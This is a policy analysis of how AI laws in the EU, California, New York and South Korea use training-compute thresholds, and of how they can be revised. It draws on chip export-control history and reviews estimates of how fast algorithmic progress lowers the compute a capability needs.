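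Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day. Controlling the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, took longer. Nvidia sold it without a licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one for the H20 and for any chip that could exchange data with memory or other chips as fast. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. A few months later the government said it would grant licences after all.

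In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy further by agreeing to consider applications for China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and exchanged data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800, qualified. The licence requirement still began at much lower scores. President Trump had announced the previous month that he would allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds, so the new figures followed a political decision about one product rather than an estimate of how much computing power would be dangerous.

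### Chips come with data sheets

Export officials can check a chip's speed more easily than AI regulators can check how much compute went into a model. A chip's speed is a fixed property that the maker prints on a data sheet, and an official who doubts the figure can buy the chip and test it. The compute used to make a model leaves no reliable mark on the finished product, so a regulator has to rely on records.

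The same clarity makes hardware limits easier to design around. Nvidia knew exactly what limits the A800 had to meet before making it, and would have lost the sale if the government had refused a licence. Developers have less reason to design around a trigger like the EU's compute threshold.

The way these limits were revised is more applicable to AI law. Officials could raise the MTOPS limit within months when the law let them, and this kept the controls workable for a decade. Replacing MTOPS with another unit required a new formula, an agreement among 40 countries and a report to Congress.

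## What AI laws count, and how their numbers can be changed

How quickly a government can correct an outdated threshold depends largely on which kind of legal document contains the number. Changing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, while officials can usually rewrite a decree or a guideline themselves. By December 2026 the EU, California, New York and South Korea all had laws that use training compute to identify the most advanced AI models, but they did not all set the number in the same kind of document.

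All of these numbers are triggers, and none of the laws forbids a developer to train a larger model.

### A temporary figure that spread

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's top speed reached 10^20 operations per second. Running at half that speed, such a cluster would need about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations.

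The order required the commerce secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and these numbers applied only until the secretary first did so. The order also described the models of concern as having "at least tens of billions of parameters", although the interim reporting rule depended on compute. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that was supposed to replace the interim numbers.

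The 10^26 threshold outlasted Biden's order. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase taken from the order. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53* (2025). New York adopted the same definition, and South Korea's science ministry took the American standard into account when it also chose 10^26. All three laws therefore use a figure that comes from the order, where its drafters expected to replace it.

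EU negotiators agreed on a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, in December 2023.

### What the EU's numbers trigger

The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose, even if its training passed the threshold.

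The AI Act itself does not contain the figure of 10^23. The closest it comes is a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission's figure is roughly the compute needed to train such a model. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with exactly a billion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens:

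10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

The two tests can classify the same model differently. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it meets the recital's test but falls below the Commission's figure. A model with 500 million parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens fails the recital's test but takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's figure.

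The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider then has extra testing, reporting and security duties. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and this period can start before the model crosses the threshold, as soon as the provider learns that it will. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

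Much of this depends on figures that developers calculate themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups wanted the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute.

The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider above the threshold may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask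 for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

The guidelines also use a compute threshold to determine who is responsible for a modified model. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 4 × 10^24. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the original compute, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold, so a company that does ordinary fine-tuning doesn't become the provider of a new model, however much the model's abilities improve.

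### What the other laws trigger

SB 53 uses compute to decide whether a developer is covered and revenue to decide how much it has to do. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". By the time it releases the model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

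A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year has heavier duties. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the dangers from models it uses internally.

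The compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer that keeps improving a model could cross the threshold long after the first run.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, in its final form, closely follows California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the act's compute threshold also covers later training and fine-tuning, and that, as in California, the most demanding requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

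South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies whose systems reach 10^26 FLOP may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's draft safety notice combined the compute figure with other risk-based criteria. When the law took effect, the government believed no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

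### The second criteria

A second criterion can make up for some of what training compute misses, but it depends on what lawmakers add and how they combine it with compute. The EU's list is the broadest. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII of the AI Act, which sets out what the Commission must consider before it designates a model:

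- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- the number of registered end users

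The annex lists parameters as one factor among several and sets no cutoff for them. Some of the other criteria cover sources of capability that a compute total leaves out. For example, the Commission could designate a small distilled model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP if it does very well on tests and can operate other software. The number of business users measures a model's reach, which matters because even a mediocre model can do widespread harm if thousands of companies depend on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the Commission's research centre, gives biased models as an example of this risk.

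These criteria require judgment, so they lack some of the advantages of a compute threshold. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, but it can't be sure how the Commission will weigh the seven criteria.

California and New York use revenue for a different purpose, to identify companies that can afford to comply. Revenue is not evidence of what a company's models can do. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties. The revenue test also can't extend the laws to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because a developer must first cross the compute threshold.

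New York's original law came closer to covering a source of capability that a compute threshold doesn't measure. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. It also applied to any model distilled from one of these, such as a smaller model trained on its outputs, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

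The cost condition also had a weakness, because it would have raised the real cutoff for ordinary models whenever computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the $100 million condition would have put the cutoff at about 1.4 × 10^26. Each year the law would have covered fewer runs of a given size, even though better algorithms were making those runs more productive.

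Legislators removed the cost tests and the distillation clause before the law took effect. Under the final definition, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a frontier model is any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law no longer covers a company that distils another developer's frontier model with a hundredth of that compute.

### Who can change the numbers

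The table gives the main thresholds, with Biden's order for comparison.

| Rule | Quantity and number | What it triggers | Second criterion | Who can change it, and how fast | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | training compute above 10^25 FLOP | tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Annex XIII, for models the Commission designates | Commission, by delegated act; others have 3 to 6 months to object | no |
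| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | training compute above 10^23 FLOP | documentation, copyright policy, data summary | ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Commission, by revising the guidelines; no set period | no change reported |
| US executive order, 2023 | training compute above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | reports to the government | parameters in the general definition | commerce secretary; no set period | revoked January 2025 |
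| California SB 53 | training compute above 10^26 operations | transparency and incident reports | revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | legislature, with yearly advice; no deadline | no change reported |
| New York RAISE Act | training compute above 10^26 operations | similar to California | revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | legislature; no deadline | compute figure kept, cost tests replaced |
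| South Korea's decree | training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP | risk management, user protection, reports | further risk-based criteria | government, by amending the decree; no set period | no change reported |

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold through delegated acts, which amend or add to non-essential parts of an EU law without new legislation. The Commission "shall" adopt these acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Although "shall" suggests a duty, the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review.

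Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new number takes effect. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*.

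The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, and to amend Annex XIII. It can therefore respond both when the compute threshold goes out of date and when a model's power comes from sources the threshold doesn't measure. But Article 51 does not clearly let it abolish the compute presumption, so replacing compute entirely with another measure might need ordinary legislation.

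Under SB 53, only California's legislature can change the law's numbers. The state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An analysis for the California State Assembly describes this role as guidance to the legislature. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the compute figure by regulation, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

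SB 53 also limits what the department is likely to recommend. The department must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that a definition applies, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could check the result. These are the main advantages of training compute, so they favour keeping it. The department must also consider thresholds in federal rules and international standards. Matching those thresholds would make it easier for companies to comply with several laws at once, but this requirement could discourage California from being the first to change its threshold if the number goes out of date.

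The reviewers' main task is to keep the definitions matched to the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow, that is a reason to raise the 10^26 threshold, even if models below it become more dangerous. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and suggested that this may require another law.

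New York's financial regulator can make rules to implement the act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But the compute and revenue figures are in the statute, which a rule normally can't override. South Korea put its figure in a decree, so the government can amend it without a vote in parliament.

A federal law could make both American states' thresholds irrelevant. Pozza, Scott and White note in an article on the RAISE Act that the Trump administration has promoted comprehensive federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state laws.

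### What governments have changed so far

The EU's threshold is the oldest still in force, and it has not changed. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still had not committed to a change.

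The same list gave low priority to the systemic-risk criteria. If those criteria were the ones in Annex XIII, the Commission was planning to look at drift first and at the criteria that deal with unmeasured power later.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission proposed this law in November 2025, and the final text is dated 8 July. Its main purpose was to make the Act easier to implement, partly because the technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late. Legislators added new powers to the article on delegated powers, but they kept the Commission's power over the compute threshold and did not change the threshold itself. This was probably deliberate, since Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission did not want to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital rules.

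The Omnibus became law less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. By early December 2026, the Commission had held the simpler power to change the threshold by delegated act for 28 months, but no such act had been reported. Slow procedure therefore does not explain the delay. The Commission may have worried about predictability, because companies were preparing for enforcement in August 2026. Bertuzzi described the threshold as a test of how to reconcile adaptability with legal certainty. The Commission would also have had to decide whether to raise the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, as France and Germany wanted, or keep covering older models that could still do harm.

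New York made the quickest revision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, who introduced them as an amendment on 6 January 2026. The amendment passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it later that month. It replaced the compute-cost test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

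New York legislators replaced one quantity with another in about three months, whereas export officials needed about ten years to replace MTOPS. It helped that no company had yet started to comply and that California had already written a definition New York could copy. The change was a political compromise to align the two states' laws, and it did not correct for progress in AI. Removing the distillation clause made the law less able to deal with one kind of progress.

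California's review can't be judged yet because the department's first report is not due until 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. Any recommendation would then need a vote in the legislature. South Korea's decree has been in force for less than a year.

As far as the public record shows, no government has changed a compute figure in any of these laws since adopting it. But this record is short, since the EU's figure is only three years old. American officials once left their export limit on computers unchanged for longer than that before raising it repeatedly. The Commission could still make a similar series of changes, but its flexibility is unproven because it has not yet used this power.

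## Estimates of how fast algorithms cut the compute a capability needs

The faster algorithms have improved since December 2023, the more out of date the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is. Published estimates of the rate of improvement range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

### The arithmetic of drift

If efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, the compute for a capability falls from *C* to *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years, so it reaches a tenth of its old level when *g*^*t* equals 10:

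*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

The table applies this to three values of *g*. The last two columns show how the compute needed changes for a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
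| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

If algorithms cut the compute a capability needs threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations in 2023 using about a twenty-seventh of the compute. If the cut is tenfold a year, the new model would need a tenth of the compute at which a model normally counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

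The bottom right figure is hard to believe. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. It is very unlikely that anyone could train a model as good as the best of 2023 with almost the same amount of compute. A rate measured over a year or two may be correct and still give absurd results when extended over several years.

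### Fitting curves to published models

Most estimates come from comparing models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked at how well each one predicted standard test texts, including Wikipedia articles. They started from a scaling law, which relates a model's loss *L* to its parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

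*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more each year, which gives newer models a larger "effective" size than their real one. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is how fast this effective size had to grow to fit the data. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and picked one that did well at predicting models they had left out.

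By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In yearly terms:

2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

The interval means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, still used this range two years later.

The main weakness is that developers adopted better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. Anson Ho, the first author, calls that assumption "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works. The essay cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The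 fitted trend implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Tests also wear out, because once most models score near the top, the scores no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then described each model's capability as

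capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute when the method stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the method. To measure *k* they needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models:

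e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so four models have a large influence on the estimate.

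### The sixtyfold estimate

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by Aaron Scher. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Scher used a simpler method than the two studies above. He measured capability with an index of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of progress at that level.

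The median across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

The results for single levels ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the level with the highest figure shows how differences between developers can distort them. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much, by Epoch's estimates. The gap arose because xAI had used its compute less efficiently than Anthropic, not because algorithms had improved tenfold in a week.

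One commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. However, the method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate, so a mistakenly low estimate can set the trend. Scher found that such errors in the database had pushed an early version of his result to 200-fold. Another problem is that the index includes newer tests, such as using software tools, that nobody was training models for in 2023.

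For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, lower than his headline estimate, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The commenter, who had called the method unreliable, made a similar forecast of about 13-fold on the same measure.

### How much models differ at one moment

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress cut the compute for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of this period and the last. The midpoints of those two parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly rate is

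7.5^(1/1.6) ≈ 3.5

Models released at the same time differed in compute efficiency by more than a year's progress. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek a little over twice as efficiently. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Shared progress of 3.5-fold a year would take about three years to produce a gap that wide. A training total of 10^25 FLOP therefore never corresponded to one level of capability, even when negotiators chose it.

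Training compute had to be calculated from parameter and token counts, which were outsiders' guesses for some of the best-known commercial models. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most doubtful guesses and found similar patterns. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had published how much compute they use at that stage.

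### Retraining old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained their own models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whereas statistical studies can only compare existing ones. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before transformers.

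Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but when the researchers combined all the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold. The effects of the changes partly overlapped, so anyone who combines the gains claimed in separate papers will overestimate progress.

A 7.9-fold gain also falls far short of 22,000-fold. To find the rest, the researchers repeated the comparison with models of different sizes. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. At a higher level, which took larger training runs, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while the newer components helped about equally at every size tested.

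Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an imaginary algorithm that is twice as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Someone who tested it only on small models would greatly underestimate how much compute it saves on large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, a further 3.7-fold gain to a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, and 2.6-fold to all other changes. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20-fold.

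The experiments were small because the researchers had little compute. Their largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 relies on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The researchers concede that better tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the gap. They did not test improvements in training data and left out everything that happens after the main training run.

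### What scale-dependence means for a threshold

If this finding holds up, much of the measured progress comes from comparisons with models that never existed, since nobody trained an LSTM with 10^22 operations. The calculated advantage over an LSTM grew when developers moved from small transformers to large ones, although the algorithm was the same. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use one improved design. The series improves by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer.

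A legal threshold drifts only if the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached goes down. Making models larger does not reduce that compute, even if it changes the comparison with LSTMs. Scher's method is noisy but more relevant here, because it follows fixed levels of capability. Scale-dependence also suggests that *g* is not constant. As a capability becomes achievable in smaller training runs, algorithms that work best in large runs help less, so the compute it needs may fall more slowly, which is another reason to distrust the bottom row of the first table.

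*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large runs but explains this differently. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because their employers kept increasing run size. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that help small models, and the compute a capability needs could keep falling. The historical data cannot settle this because compute for the largest runs grew throughout the period.

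### How much compute the innovations took

A government might try to slow drift by limiting the research behind it. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, looked at whether limits on compute would restrict that research. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for each one added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it.

The totals were small. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which engineers could check with short tests. About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a law had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore hardly applies to the research that makes it go out of date. However, among innovations that did need training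 runs, the compute used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Barnett did not retrain anything, and the published experiments account for only part of the compute used. Failed attempts and innovations that companies keep secret rarely appear in papers. Developers may also need far larger runs to find out whether an idea still works at scale. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so some of the other half might have been possible too.

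### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 200 around a forecast of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.5-fold | not stated as a yearly range |
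| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | retrained models, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | depends on how well LSTMs scale |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard mathematics problems, their estimate of the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Developers may have been working especially hard on mathematics. They can also train models to do well on a popular test without improving them much at anything else, in which case progress on the test overstates general progress.

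Post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, explains more. The 2024 study deliberately left it out, while Scher's data include its benefits. Epoch AI's survey of the estimates puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, though these models also compute for longer before answering. The 2025 benchmark study found that the capability of the leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup began some months before the first reasoning models, but its authors think those models probably explain why progress after September 2024 ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend. A rate estimated from the years before 2023 may be out of date.

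Better training data may matter more than either. Ho points out in his essay that if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gap comes from data, because developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text generated by other models. The studies of published models mostly count this as algorithmic progress. The cause doesn't matter for a compute threshold, because the compute a capability needs falls either way.

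Data quality and post-training may also explain why two findings seem to conflict. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain most from better algorithms, while Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency gains matter most for small models. The first group tested designs on fixed data. The second compared finished products, including small models that had learned from stronger ones. New designs could help the largest runs most, and better data could let small models reach a given capability with less compute.

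Ho's best guess for all of this together is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He admits that his guess might change from day to day. That uncertainty is fair, because the evidence rules out a very slow rate more convincingly than it supports any particular number. The data behind these estimates stop in 2025, so they would not show a change of pace in 2026.

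### Prices are a different measure

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That is close to Ho's guess for training compute but doesn't confirm it, because the price of using a model also depends on what chips cost and how hard companies compete.

Training compute and running costs can move in opposite directions. The Commission's example model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than the one with 3.8 billion, but it should be cheaper to run because each token passes through fewer parameters. A developer who trains a small model for longer to save on running costs will lower the price of a given score but increase training compute.

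*The Price of Progress* (2025), which shares several authors with the retraining study, tried to isolate how much of the fall in prices comes from algorithms. The price of a given level of performance fell fivefold to tenfold a year. The decline was about threefold a year after limiting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cautions that the threefold figure depends on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

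*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that threefold figure with the 2024 statistical estimate and a figure of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and remarks on how closely they agree. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the first figure is about running models, the second is about training them, and Amodei's is a guess.

### More developers, and stronger leaders

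*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, identifies two effects of better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer, including the leaders, can reach greater capabilities with the compute it already has.

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP, a leading company can afford 10^26 FLOP, and a start-up can afford 10^24. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the start-up can build a model with that capability while staying well below the EU's threshold. The leading company stays ahead because it can also train a model that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP.

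Mertens and colleagues found some evidence that the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen, while the best performance still depends mostly on scale. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When they included smaller developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. For the top models, between 80 and 90 percent of performance came from the size of the training runs, which grew about 5,000-fold in their data. The 5,000-fold figure depends on an unofficial estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and may be much too high, but scale remained the main factor when they removed such estimates.

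Leading developers benefit from both growing compute and better algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the combined effect is the same as compute growing about fifteenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more conservative estimate of tenfold a year for hardware, spending and algorithms combined.

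Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several tests. More people can get access this way than in the start-up example, because a person who downloads a finished model needs no training compute.

### Capability is not the same as danger

These studies measured how well models predict Wikipedia text or score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. None measured how fast the compute needed for a dangerous capability is falling. A model that scores 15 percent on MMLU-Pro is not dangerous, however little compute it needs. Since the rate differs between mathematics and general knowledge, it may also differ for planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. To find out, researchers would have to give models of many sizes and dates the same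 tests of those skills. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that even good benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

A regulator could know *g* exactly and still not know whether 10^25 was a sensible threshold to start with. If the compute requirement fell tenfold, many more companies could match the models that crossed the threshold in 2023 without crossing it themselves. How much that matters depends on whether the 2023 models were harmless or only just short of being dangerous.

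## Which models the thresholds catch and miss

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first known AI model to take more than 10^25 operations to train. By the end of that year, when EU negotiators chose the figure, four models had passed it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33.

### How many models are above the line

To find the 33 models, Epoch AI's researchers searched large developers' releases, the top of the benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded open models. They counted all versions built on one training run as a single model. Two of the 33 were also above 10^26, the American and South Korean threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The researchers thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out that some had crossed it.

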